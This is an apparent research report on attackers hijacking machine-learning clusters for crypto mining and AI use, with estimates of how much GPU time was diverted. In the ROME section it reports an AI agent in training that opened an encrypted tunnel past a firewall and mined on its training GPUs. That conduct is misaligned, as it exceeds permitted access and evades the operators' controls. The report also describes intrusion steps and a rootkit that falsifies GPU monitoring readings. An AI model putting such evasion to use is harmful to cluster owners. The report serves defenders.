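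Attackers were still finding Ray installations without a working login in late October 2026. At that time, Elastic Security Labs, the research group of the software company Elastic, observed an intrusion that began at an exposed Ray job agent, the part of Ray that handles submitted jobs on a node. The intruders used a toolset called SANSAR, which Elastic described in November.

The intruders first submitted jobs that listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to a server outside the cluster, according to The Hacker News's account of Elastic's report. This told them what hardware they had before they put in more effort, whereas many earlier attackers had installed a miner wherever they could and found out afterwards whether the hardware was any good.

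The intruders then used another job to open a reverse shell and added their own SSH key to the account so that they could return without going through Ray. After gaining administrator rights, they installed a rootkit, a program that changes what the operating system reports. It ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and hid chosen processes, folders and network connections. They also added it to the files that Linux loads at the start of every boot, so it could return after a restart.

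SANSAR is the program that supervises the mining. It receives commands over Tor, a network that conceals where its users' traffic goes, and runs XMRig to mine on CPUs or SRBMiner-MULTI to mine on GPUs. The intruders renamed these miners "kurt" and "tilki", Turkish for "wolf" and "fox", but the names don't establish that the intruders are Turkish. SANSAR can also send a stream of connection requests to an address the operator chooses, which could be used for denial-of-service attacks. If the owner removed SANSAR, the intruders still had a separate backdoor, which looked up the address of its control server in a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain.

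Even when a rootkit hides the miner's process, the GPUs are still obviously hot and fully occupied, with no visible program to account for it. SANSAR's developers dealt with this by altering the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML).

Programs normally use NVML to find out what a GPU is doing. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, tracks how busy and how hot the chip is, how much power it draws and which programs are using it. A monitoring tool calls a function in NVML, which gets these figures from the driver, instead of reading the chip directly. NVIDIA's own command-line tool, nvidia-smi, works this way, as do many of the dashboards that administrators use to monitor whole clusters.

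SANSAR's altered version sits between the monitoring tools and the genuine figures. It removes the miner from the list of programs that use the GPU and replaces three of the readings:

| Reading | What the altered library reports |
|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0% |
| Temperature | A random value from 36 to 46 °C |
| Power | A random value from 100 to 200 watts |

The tools show false readings because the library is their only source. A dashboard that collects figures from hundreds of nodes will display the false ones, and an administrator who doubts it and runs nvidia-smi on the node will get the same answer, since both rely on that library. Checking one reading against another doesn't help much either, because the false temperature is low enough to match the false idle reading. The random variation is probably there to make the figures look live, as a temperature that never changed would suggest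 a broken sensor.

In ShadowRay 2.0, Oligo Security had only inferred a hidden GPU miner from a 0% reading on Ray's dashboard. With SANSAR, investigators had the altered library and could see that it was built to report 0%. An owner can therefore no longer treat a clean NVML record as proof that the GPUs were idle, at least on a machine where an intruder has had administrator rights.

SANSAR is the best evidence so far that intruders specifically wanted GPUs. They listed the GPUs first, brought a miner for them, and put considerable effort into a disguise that would be pointless on a machine with only CPUs. The listed tools do not show which GPU models the intruders found or how long the GPU miner ran, so they give no figure for diverted accelerator-hours.

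The disguise changes what software on the machine reports, so a power meter outside the server would still record the GPUs' actual power draw. And if the library reports 0% whatever the GPU is doing, it does so for the owner's work too. An administrator who checked the dashboard during a large training run would see idle GPUs and have good reason to be suspicious.

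## Running AI models on hijacked hardware

An intruder who takes over an A100 could use it for AI instead of mining cryptocurrency. Security companies now report many attacks as "LLMjacking", the theft of access to large language models, but the term covers very different uses of hardware. A stranger who sends questions to an exposed model server uses the victim's own chips, while a thief who uses a stolen key to a commercial model runs it on the provider's chips and leaves the victim with the bill. Loading a model onto seized GPUs, or training one there, most closely resembles what the miners did.

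People have certainly used open servers and stolen keys to run AI models. The best evidence that anyone tried to train a model on hijacked GPUs comes from a single machine that ran for five minutes.

### Open model servers

Ollama has no login. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can query its models, download new ones to it or delete the owner's. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of internet scanning found 175,000 such servers, although a core of 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The larger figure includes servers that were open only briefly, and it is a poor guide to the number of GPUs because people also run Ollama on laptops.

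*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an attempt to build a business on exposed AI servers. Bots scan the internet for these servers. About two to eight hours after they find one, machines linked to an online marketplace test which models it has and how well they answer. The marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the usual price.

Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their accounts of the testing and the marketplace are well supported, because they observed the testing on their own honeypots and the marketplace advertises on Discord and Telegram. But they do not trace any customer's request to a victim's server. Their figure of 35,000 attack sessions counts contacts with honeypots, some of which may be unrelated to the marketplace. By late January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic came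 from a separate campaign against MCP servers.

The marketplace's customers also pay for access to commercial providers. A badly protected gateway such as LiteLLM can supply that access because it holds its owner's API keys, whereas a hijacked server with a small free model cannot.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, also concluded that scanners were looking for such gateways. Its Ollama honeypots recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, visitors tried to make the server contact an address they controlled. The campaign included a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thought the visitors were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws, because they used a standard testing service.

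The other campaign made up 88% of the total. Two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days and tried more than 73 model endpoints. The senders asked trivial questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, probably to find out which model would answer without setting off an alarm. GreyNoise considered them professionals because the same addresses had been used in many earlier attacks on known software flaws.

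One of the two addresses, which accounted for 30,514 of the sessions, is in a range that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the marketplace. The two companies were therefore probably watching some of the same people, so adding their counts would overstate the number of attackers. The probing also used very little computing time. If each of the 80,469 sessions had taken one second on a real GPU, the total would have been less than a day.

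In a noncommercial experiment reported in *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated checks to identify the server and its models. Some visitors tried to install miners or overload the server, and others tried to use it to run agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions.

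In June 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig caught an automated hacking tool using a model on an open Ollama server to make its decisions (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). The tool was built to scan a target, match what it found with known flaws, write code to exploit them and search for passwords, querying the model at each stage. It ran for about 15 hours over four sessions on 12 and 14 June. Because the tool sent its full instructions with every request, Sysdig could see how it worked and how its developer extended it during the day.

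All the targets were on private networks. They included practice applications that the developer had set up, and addresses in a range used by the HackTheBox training labs. Clark calls the developer a threat actor but accepts that the tool could have a legitimate purpose. In Clark's view, using somebody else's server without permission is illegal either way.

The tool requested four open models. Three have 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a single consumer GPU. The fourth, with 70 billion, appeared only in the first requests. The tool also requested three commercial models that Ollama does not offer, which suggests the developer had switched from a paid service to a free one. Clark does not describe the server's hardware. If the server had one GPU and the tool kept it busy throughout, the developer took 15 accelerator-hours.

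Others had done something similar in March. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three people who connected AI agents to the company's honeypots. One aimed an automated attack tool at a real French auction site, but Zenity blocked the attempt. Another set up a large collection of hacking tools without giving them a target, and the third apparently wanted help with reverse-engineering websites. An open server is attractive for such work because it is free to use and requires no account.

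### Stolen keys and a five-minute GPU rental

A thief with a stolen key to a commercial model can usually use a better model than an open Ollama server would offer, without touching the victim's hardware. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimates that a thief using the most advanced models of the time could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people in sanctioned countries or people a model provider had banned.

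*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a break-in to an Amazon Web Services account on 28 November 2025, in which the intruder used both the victim's access to commercial models and rented GPUs. The intruder found working credentials in publicly readable storage and had administrator rights eight minutes later, probably with a language model's help. The intruder then called nine models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using its own and other companies' models. Brucato and Clark don't report how many requests the intruder made or what they cost.

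Next, the intruder tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, an Amazon machine with eight H100s, but Amazon had no capacity available. The intruder then started a p4d.24xlarge, which has eight A100s and costs $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. This run cost about $2.73 and used about two-thirds of an accelerator-hour. Amazon owned the GPUs, so the victim lost money rather than the use of its own machines.

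Brucato and Clark first state that the intruder launched GPU machines for model training, but later say the goal is unclear and may have been to resell the computing time. The evidence for training is a script that the intruder uploaded to the victim's storage. The script was meant to install training software, start training a model with 12 billion parameters and open a Jupyter server to the internet, which would have given the intruder a way back in. But it relied on training code from a GitHub repository that does not exist, probably because a language model had invented the address, so the training would almost certainly have failed.

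Even with working code, five minutes would have achieved nothing. By a common rule, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 12 billion parameters would therefore need 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would take eight A100s running at 40% of their top speed about 200 days. Adapting an existing model, which the script also allowed for, can take far less time.

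### An AI agent that mined on its own training servers

In another case, an AI system apparently diverted GPUs to mining without an outside intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training process favors the approaches that succeed. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts by the training servers to reach parts of the internal network, along with traffic that looked like mining.

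The team first suspected a break-in or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and that ROME had started the steps that led to it. In one case, ROME opened an encrypted tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Like a reverse shell, such a tunnel can let an outsider get past the firewall. The team also observed GPU capacity being used for mining instead of training. ROME's tasks did not include opening a tunnel or running a miner.

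The matching times and logs are good evidence that ROME's actions caused the traffic. The team's account of the mining omits the number of GPUs, the hours, and the commands, so it is hard to tell whether ROME set out to mine or ran somebody else's code that contained a miner.

Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), overstates what happened. The agent, ROME, exceeded the limits its research team intended, but the team did not report that the model had moved to other machines. The text of The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* is more careful and describes an attempt to mine.

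An outside attacker needs an exposed service or a stolen login, and usually keeps the mined coins. ROME already had permission to run code on the servers, so a password on the control software would not have stopped it, and nobody is known to have profited. The firewall detected the mining by checking outgoing traffic, which can also reveal an outsider's miner. The case does not belong in a count of compromised clusters because the team found no outsider behind it.

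### What scattered machines can run and train

An attacker with a few hijacked clusters in different places would find some AI work easy and some nearly impossible. The main limits are each node's memory and how much data the nodes must exchange.

| Use | What each node needs | What the nodes exchange | Suited to scattered clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a model | Memory for the whole model | Nothing | Yes |
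| Adapting a small model on one node | Several times the memory needed to run it | Nothing | Yes, if the attacker keeps the node long enough |
| Producing practice attempts for reinforcement learning | Memory for the whole model | New versions of the model from time to time | Fairly well |
| Training a large model | Several large accelerators | Gigabytes at a time, for weeks | Badly |

A model has to fit in the accelerators' memory to run quickly. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and one with 70 billion takes up 140 GB. A node with eight 80 GB A100s can hold either. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs 671 GB even at one byte per parameter, slightly more than the node's 640 GB.

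Ten hijacked nodes that each hold a copy of the model can serve ten users without exchanging data, and if an owner shuts one down, the other nine keep running. An attacker could also split a larger model across several nodes, but generating each token would require passing data through all of them. With four nodes and a delay of 100 milliseconds per hop, the delays alone would limit a user to two or three tokens a second.

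Training a model takes more memory than running it because the machines must also store corrections to the parameters and a running record of past corrections. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than 1,100 GB for 70 billion parameters. In the simplest method of sharing the work, the machines exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections, at 60 megabits per second, would require about 235,000 exchanges of eight days each, or 5,000 years in total. Data centres have much faster connections, but even at 10 gigabits per second the exchanges would take 32 years.

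Newer methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Sites can also send only the largest changes, in rounded form. But the copies drift apart if they train alone for too long. In tests for *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), eight machines on 100-megabit links spent 36% of their time computing when they combined changes every 100 steps, and 85% when they combined them every 1,000. Combining less often also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2. Adding sites also makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

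These methods have nevertheless produced a large and useful model, so large models no longer have to be trained in one place. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and about 17 contributed at a time. The model performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

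The participants still needed machines with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips each. The reported batch sizes and timings suggest the run took about eleven weeks. An attacker repeating it on hijacked hardware would have to keep about 17 such machines running for that long, or keep finding replacements.

The attacker would also have to hide a lot of traffic. The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged their changes, which took 70 seconds on average. Lidin and colleagues report this time for download speeds of up to 500 megabits per second, but their compression settings imply that each machine had to download about 37 GB per exchange, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The connections were probably faster than stated. With an exchange about every 21 minutes, each machine would have downloaded about 2.5 terabytes a day. A miner exchanges very little data with its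 pool, so an owner who monitors network traffic would be much more likely to notice training than mining.

Mixed and unreliable hardware is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In other tests, training continued after whole groups of chips had failed, and chips of different generations worked together without harming the result. However, Google controlled all of these machines, so it did not risk an owner discovering the job and shutting it down.

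In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates from a simulation that training a large model over 100-megabit links costs about three times as much as training it at one site. A hijacker would not pay for the computing, but would need roughly three times as many machines or three times as long.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines, because some can update the model while others use a slightly older version to produce attempts at problems. Machines that only produce attempts don't need the extra memory for training and can tolerate slow links. More than 800 nodes contributed to INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing as the training, according to Epoch AI. Hijacked nodes could produce attempts if a well-connected cluster elsewhere did the training, but none of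 the attackers described so far is known to have used them this way.

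## How much accelerator time attackers diverted

No security company, cloud provider or government agency appears to have published a figure for how much accelerator time attackers took, either in any one year or since 2018. Almost no report on an individual campaign gives enough detail to calculate how much that campaign took. Any estimate of the total therefore has to rely on the few prices, rankings and payouts that researchers did publish.

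The quantity itself is easy to define. For each hijacked cluster *i*, take the number of accelerators *n*, the share *s* of their capacity that the attacker used, and the number of hours *h* for which this went on. The diverted accelerator-hours are

*D* = Σ *n<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>* × *h<sub>i</sub>*

added up over all hijacked clusters. If a miner runs at full speed on half of a cluster's 80 GPUs for ten hours, that cluster adds 80 × 0.5 × 10 = 400 accelerator-hours. If the miner uses only the CPUs, *s* is zero and the cluster adds nothing, however many GPUs it has.

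| Case | Accelerators (*n*) | Attacker's share (*s*) | Hours (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow, 2021 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| ShadowRay, 2024 | Not published; hundreds of clusters | Not published | Up to 34 days for the first miner noticed |
| Largest cluster in ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Not published; priced at $3–4 million a year | Not published for GPUs | Not published |
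| Stolen Amazon account, November 2025 | 8 A100s | Not published | Five minutes |
| ComfyUI botnet, 2026 | Listed in the operator's database, not published | Not published | Earning by 28 March |
| SANSAR, 2026 | Listed by the intruders, not published | Not published | Not published |

The stolen Amazon account has the most complete record. The intruder diverted at most two-thirds of an accelerator-hour and may not have started any work in the five minutes. Every other case lacks at least two of the three terms needed to calculate the total.

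### Working back from the value of the hardware

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised in the 2024 attacks on Ray were worth almost a billion dollars. It did not specify which chips were involved, or whether the figure was the price of buying them or of renting them for a certain time, so the estimate can't be converted into a number of chips.

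The only price in Oligo's article is $858,480 a year for one Amazon machine, or $98 for every hour of the year. This is close to what Amazon charged at the time for a p5.48xlarge, which has eight H100s. If the billion dollars means a year's rent and every machine was of this kind, it would cover about 1,165 machines, or 9,300 H100s.

The number of chips depends on the assumptions, and the chips differ in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts them on one scale, H100-equivalents, by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically do per second by the number an H100 can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. An A100 can do 624 trillion, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100.

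| What the billion dollars might mean | Machines | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's rent of eight-H100 machines at $98 an hour | 1,165 | 9,300 H100s | 9,300 |
| A year's rent of eight-A100 machines at $32.77 an hour | 3,480 | 27,900 A100s | 8,800 |
| The purchase of eight-H100 servers at an assumed $300,000 each | 3,330 | 26,700 H100s | 26,700 |

The first two rows differ threefold in the number of chips but hardly at all in computing power, because Amazon charged about a third as much for the slower machine. Mistaking A100s for H100s therefore barely changes the estimate of computing power, but confusing rent with purchase nearly triples it. The estimate should exclude money spent on machines without GPUs.

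Such machines, or cheap GPUs, seem to account for a lot of the money. If the clusters were as large as Oligo's researchers said, even 200 of them would have had more than 20,000 servers. A billion dollars a year spread over 20,000 servers is $50,000 each, or $5.71 an hour, while a single H100 cost $12.25 an hour at Amazon's top rate. Oligo also wrote that most of the GPU models it found were out of stock, which suggests demand for them, but its example was the A6000, a workstation card.

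The well-supported part of the campaign lasted 34 days, or 816 hours. If 9,300 H100s had mined at full speed throughout, the attackers would have diverted 7.6 million accelerator-hours. Many later articles repeated a duration of seven months, which would raise the total to 45 million. Both figures assume that every machine had the most expensive GPUs, that attackers broke into all of them on the first day, and that the owners got no further use from the GPUs. The first assumption is very probably false, and the other two are nearly as doubtful.

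The same method gives a far smaller result for ShadowRay 2.0. Lumelsky and Elbaz priced the largest hijacked cluster, which had more than a thousand nodes, at $3 million to $4 million a year, and an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. The cluster's price works out to $342 to $457 an hour. Dividing the low cluster price by the high A100 price, and the high cluster price by the low A100 price, gives a range of about 85 to 150 A100s, or 27 to 47 H100-equivalents.

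That range leaves no money for the thousand nodes' CPUs and memory, so the real number of A100s was probably lower. It may have been zero, because the pair found the A100s on a cluster they described separately. If there were 150 A100s and all mined from 10 November, when the campaign's second wave began, until the report on 18 November, the attackers diverted about 29,000 accelerator-hours. If the attackers took only 60% of the GPUs, as one of their earlier programs did, the total falls to about 17,000.

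The choice of rental price can matter as much as any of this. An H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A year after that low, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 and an index of actual transactions at $2.74. Dividing Oligo's billion dollars by $2.74 an hour instead of Amazon's $12.25 changes the estimate from 9,300 H100s to 41,700 through the choice of price alone.

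### Working back from mining income

Mining income is better evidence in principle. A pool pays for completed work, so an account's income already reflects throttling, crashes and idle hours. Dividing that income by one GPU's hourly earnings gives the diverted accelerator-hours without separate values for *n*, *s* and *h*.

A researcher's experiment with Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in April 2026, allows this method to be tested against a known answer. Pearl's miners earn coins, called PRL, by multiplying matrices on GPUs. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) describes renting several RTX 3090 gaming cards and running the standard mining program on them for about eight hours. The mining pool paid out 1.2477 PRL.

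Basu estimated that an RTX 3090 earned 0.26 PRL an hour. An investigator who knew only the payout of 1.2477 PRL would divide it by that rate and get 4.8 GPU-hours. But Basu paid about $5.70 in rent, at 17 to 28 cents an hour for each card, which buys 20 to 34 GPU-hours. The income method therefore gives a result four to seven times too low.

The pool pays each miner according to their share of the most recent work, so a newcomer earns little at first, which probably explains part of the error. Basu may also have paid for hours when the cards were not yet mining. The error was larger in an even shorter session, in which an AMD accelerator mined for 22 minutes and earned 0.01 PRL rather than the roughly 0.3 PRL expected from its measured speed. An attacker who mined for weeks would leave a more reliable record than either test.

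It is safer to measure the payout in coins than in dollars. Basu values a PRL at 76 cents, which makes the payout worth 95 cents, but the net loss in the same table is correct only if the payout was worth 26 cents, or 21 cents a coin. Both prices appear elsewhere in the study, and PRL had traded at $1.70 a few days before. An investigator who used the wrong day's price could misstate the payout's value by a factor of eight.

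A GPU's earnings also change quickly, because the network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so each miner gets less as more join. Basu's figures for the end of May, at 76 cents a coin, put an H100's earnings at about $39 a day. In June, *How to Mine Pearl (PRL) in 2026* (2026), from the profit-tracking site MiningBoard, listed a payment of $0.0419 a day for each trillion attempts per second. At the speeds Basu gives for an H100, that is $21 to $29 a day. By late August, MiningBoard listed an H100's profit at $7.93 a day, which may already have electricity costs subtracted.

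Suppose an investigator finds a hijacker's account that earns $1,000 a day. Earning that much would have required about 26 H100s at the end of May and about 126 in late August. The hijacker could also be using slower chips. An A100 would have earned $3 to $5 a day in June, so the same $1,000 would have required 200 to 320 of them.

A machine's speed doesn't fully reveal which chip it uses. Basu sorted 8,012 machines in one pool by hash rate, and the A100, a data-centre chip, fell into the same class as the RTX 3090, a gaming card. H100s are easier to identify because they are much faster, though a better chip that has been slowed down could be mistaken for a lesser model.

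No published record of a hijacking gives an income figure usable in this calculation. Oligo Security reported the 2024 attacker's rank in a Zephyr pool, which depends on how much everyone else was mining. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw regular payouts from a Monero pool to the attackers but did not report the amounts. The ComfyUI operator's pool account comes closest to a usable record, because it was earning money and the operator did install a GPU miner.

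Even exact figures for Monero or Zephyr income would be little help in estimating diverted GPU time, because miners of these coins use CPUs. For example, a Monero income that corresponds to 100 server CPUs could come from 50 machines with two CPUs and eight GPUs each, which contain 400 GPUs in total, or from ordinary web servers with no GPUs. Monero also conceals the amounts and recipients of payments on its public ledger, so nobody can reconstruct an attacker's earnings from the ledger once the mining pool has deleted the account.

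The income method works in theory for GPU mining, but it has not yet produced an estimate for any of these campaigns. The price method has produced two estimates, and the larger one depends on a billion-dollar figure that Oligo did not explain.

### A small part of the world's chips

Even the larger estimate is tiny next to the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The 16 million figure assumes that a chip takes three months to get from the manufacturer into service.

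Liang (2026) reports a newer figure in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, from Epoch AI's July 2026 survey of more than 60 very large sites. Together the sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents, around 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million. That total may be somewhat too high because some of the sites were still under construction. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of December 2025 would have become about 35 million by the end of July. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the two totals are compatible.

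The diverted chips are best compared with the number that existed at the time of each attack. In November 2025, the 27 to 47 H100-equivalents in the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster were two or three of every million in service. There is no equally direct figure for March 2024, but working backwards at Li's growth rate gives a world total of perhaps 4 million. The 9,300 H100s would have been about one in 400 of these. That is a large share for attackers who mostly relied on missing passwords, which is another reason to doubt that the number was so high.

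Since then the supply has grown much faster than any plausible estimate of theft. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). At that pace it ships the equivalent of 9,300 H100s in about ten hours. The world's 44 million H100-equivalents could do 7.6 million H100-hours of work in a little over ten minutes.

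### What the hardware could have trained

The comparison with training runs makes the larger estimate look more serious. Training rarely reaches a chip's top speed, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second and an H100 about 990 trillion, half its 8-bit rate. Over a year, the totals at 40% are:

- for 150 A100s, 150 × 312 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds, or about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations;
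- for 9,300 H100s, about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the same calculation.

In a year, the attackers could have done enough computation on the cluster to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, which its participants trained over the internet, took slightly less. In the eight days of the second wave, the attackers could have done about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, not quite enough to train the 12-billion-parameter model that the intruder in the stolen Amazon account apparently had in mind.

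The second total is in the range of the computation used to train leading commercial models. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and that of the largest later models at a few times 10<sup>26</sup>. This does not mean the 2024 attackers could have trained such a model. In the 34 days for which there is good evidence, the 9,300 H100s would have performed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the chips would have been spread over hundreds of separate clusters with slow links between them. The companies that train such models also have methods and data that a group of miners does not.

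### Why the estimates could be wrong

Some errors make the estimates too low. Security companies find victims by scanning the internet, watching their own customers' machines or following an attacker's tools, and they have looked at Ray far more closely than at most other software. An intruder who entered a private cluster with a stolen password would not appear in a scan. Owners who find a miner can remove it without telling anyone. Because readings were falsified in SANSAR, other victims may have looked for GPU mining and found none.

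A large botnet could also divert more accelerator time than a single large GPU cluster, even if few of its machines had GPUs. The Hacker News' *PoeLLM Malware Infects 3,400+ Servers to Expand Crypto Mining Botnet* (2026) reports that PoeLLM, part of a campaign called Canto Incognito, reached more than 3,400 servers. Most of them probably had no GPU. But if one in twenty had a single GPU, and the attackers mined on those GPUs for a month, they would have diverted about 124,000 accelerator-hours, four times the highest estimate for the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster. The one-in-twenty share is only an assumption, and the GPUs could have been old or cheap.

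Other errors make the estimates too high. Counts of open servers include honeypots, which may report GPUs they don't have. News articles have described exposed servers as compromised, and compromised servers as if they were all mining. Rival groups also broke into the same clusters and killed each other's miners, so reports of two attacks may involve the same GPUs. Some of those GPUs were probably doing the owner's work most of the time.

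An attacker who throttles a miner to 60% of a cluster's processors gets less processor time per hour than one who takes everything, but the owner is less likely to notice, so the miner may run for longer. If it runs two-thirds longer, it takes as much processor time in total. An estimate that corrects for throttling but assumes the same running time could therefore be too low.

The formula multiplies its terms, so moderate uncertainty in each produces very large uncertainty in the result. If attackers in the 2024 campaign had access to between 500 and 9,300 high-end GPUs, used 10% to 100% of their capacity, and kept them for between one week and 34 days, they diverted between 8,400 and 7.6 million accelerator-hours, a 900-fold range. These input ranges are guesses, and only the 9,300 GPUs and the 34 days have any connection to published figures. The lower totals are more believable, because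 two of the three miners that Oligo described were for coins that suit CPUs, and the only GPU it named was not a high-end data-centre model.

### Pearl and the value of a stolen GPU

Before 2026, a hijacked data-centre GPU earned a miner little. The most expensive parts of an A100 or H100 are the circuits that multiply matrices, and mining the usual coins did not use them. Ethash, the algorithm Ethereum used until 2022, depends mainly on the speed of a chip's memory. Smaller coins still use it. An A100 making roughly 170 million attempts a second would have earned about 50 cents a day at the rates MiningBoard listed in June 2026.

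Pearl pays miners for the arithmetic these chips do best. Its design comes from *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), by Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, who wanted to replace the wasted effort of ordinary mining with a calculation that AI companies need anyway. The miner chooses two large matrices of whole numbers and publishes a hash of them, so the matrices cannot be swapped later. The hash determines noise that the miner adds to the matrices before multiplying them in small blocks. The miner then condenses and hashes the results for each block. A low enough hash is a solution, which others can check by recalculating one block instead of the whole product.

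For large matrices, the additional work is provably negligible compared with a standard multiplication. In theory, a company could therefore answer its customers' questions with an AI model and mine at the same time with almost no extra computation. But the network checks only whether the arithmetic is correct, not whether anyone needed the result. Basu found that random numbers pass the check and that the most popular mining program appears to contain no code for running AI models, so a hijacker can use a small program and needs neither a model nor customers.

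Pearl mining also suits scattered machines. Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, on a site run by the mining company Luxor, notes that Pearl needs little memory, storage or CPU power and none of the fast networking that a training cluster requires. A hijacker with one GPU in each of a hundred places can therefore mine as well as someone with a hundred GPUs in one room. In Basu's tests the mining program used less than 4 GB of GPU memory, so it could fit alongside many owners' models, though it would slow them by keeping the GPU busy.

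At the end of May, an eight-H100 node could earn about $314 a day mining Pearl, while eight A100s mining an Ethash coin would have earned about $4. This gave attackers a much stronger reason to look for open Ray clusters with H100s and install GPU miners on them.

The advantage shrank quickly as more people mined. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that the daily revenue of an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, had halved to $17.19. By the end of August, the eight-H100 node would have made about $63 a day. MiningBoard then listed up to $52 a day for renting out a single H100 for AI work, more than six times what the card made from Pearl. A thief who resold computing time would earn more than one who mined, but would have to find customers and keep the machine running for them.

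Falling returns matter less to hijackers than to honest miners. Basu calculated that someone renting an H100 at $1.50 an hour would break even at 70 cents a coin, and anyone paying a typical rate of $4 would need a much higher coin price. Hijackers pay for neither the machine nor the electricity, so they can keep mining at any price above zero. If Pearl's price falls and paying miners leave, each remaining miner will receive a larger share of the coins, and stolen hardware could make up more of the network than it did during the rush.

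No campaign against machine-learning clusters is known to have mined Pearl, so this argument rests on incentives so far. The ComfyUI operator chose Conflux for the GPUs in March, before Pearl existed. Attackers do sometimes select victims by their GPUs. The Hacker News (2026) relayed Microsoft's account of malware that poses as hardware-monitoring and graphics-driver tools, probably to reach people with powerful graphics cards. But those victims own personal computers, so this campaign is not evidence that anyone mined Pearl on a cluster.

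Pearl could also make such thefts easier to measure. In the pool that Basu studied, each machine's hash rate is public, and 249 of the 8,012 machines ran at the speed of an H100. Pearl's official pool accepts only H100s and H200s, according to Philpot, so these GPUs probably made up a larger share of the whole network. Nearly all of them may belong to people who paid for them. But if investigators found a Pearl account on a hijacked cluster, they could look up how many machines were mining for it and how fast. Recording those speeds over time would give a usable estimate of the H100-hours taken.

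## How long intrusions lasted before detection

Most published durations measure how long a system was open to the internet or how long the attackers had been active against anyone. News articles often treat either figure as the time a victim's system spent mining without the victim knowing. To work out how much accelerator time an attacker diverted, an investigator needs to know how many hours the attacker used one victim's chips, which neither figure measures.

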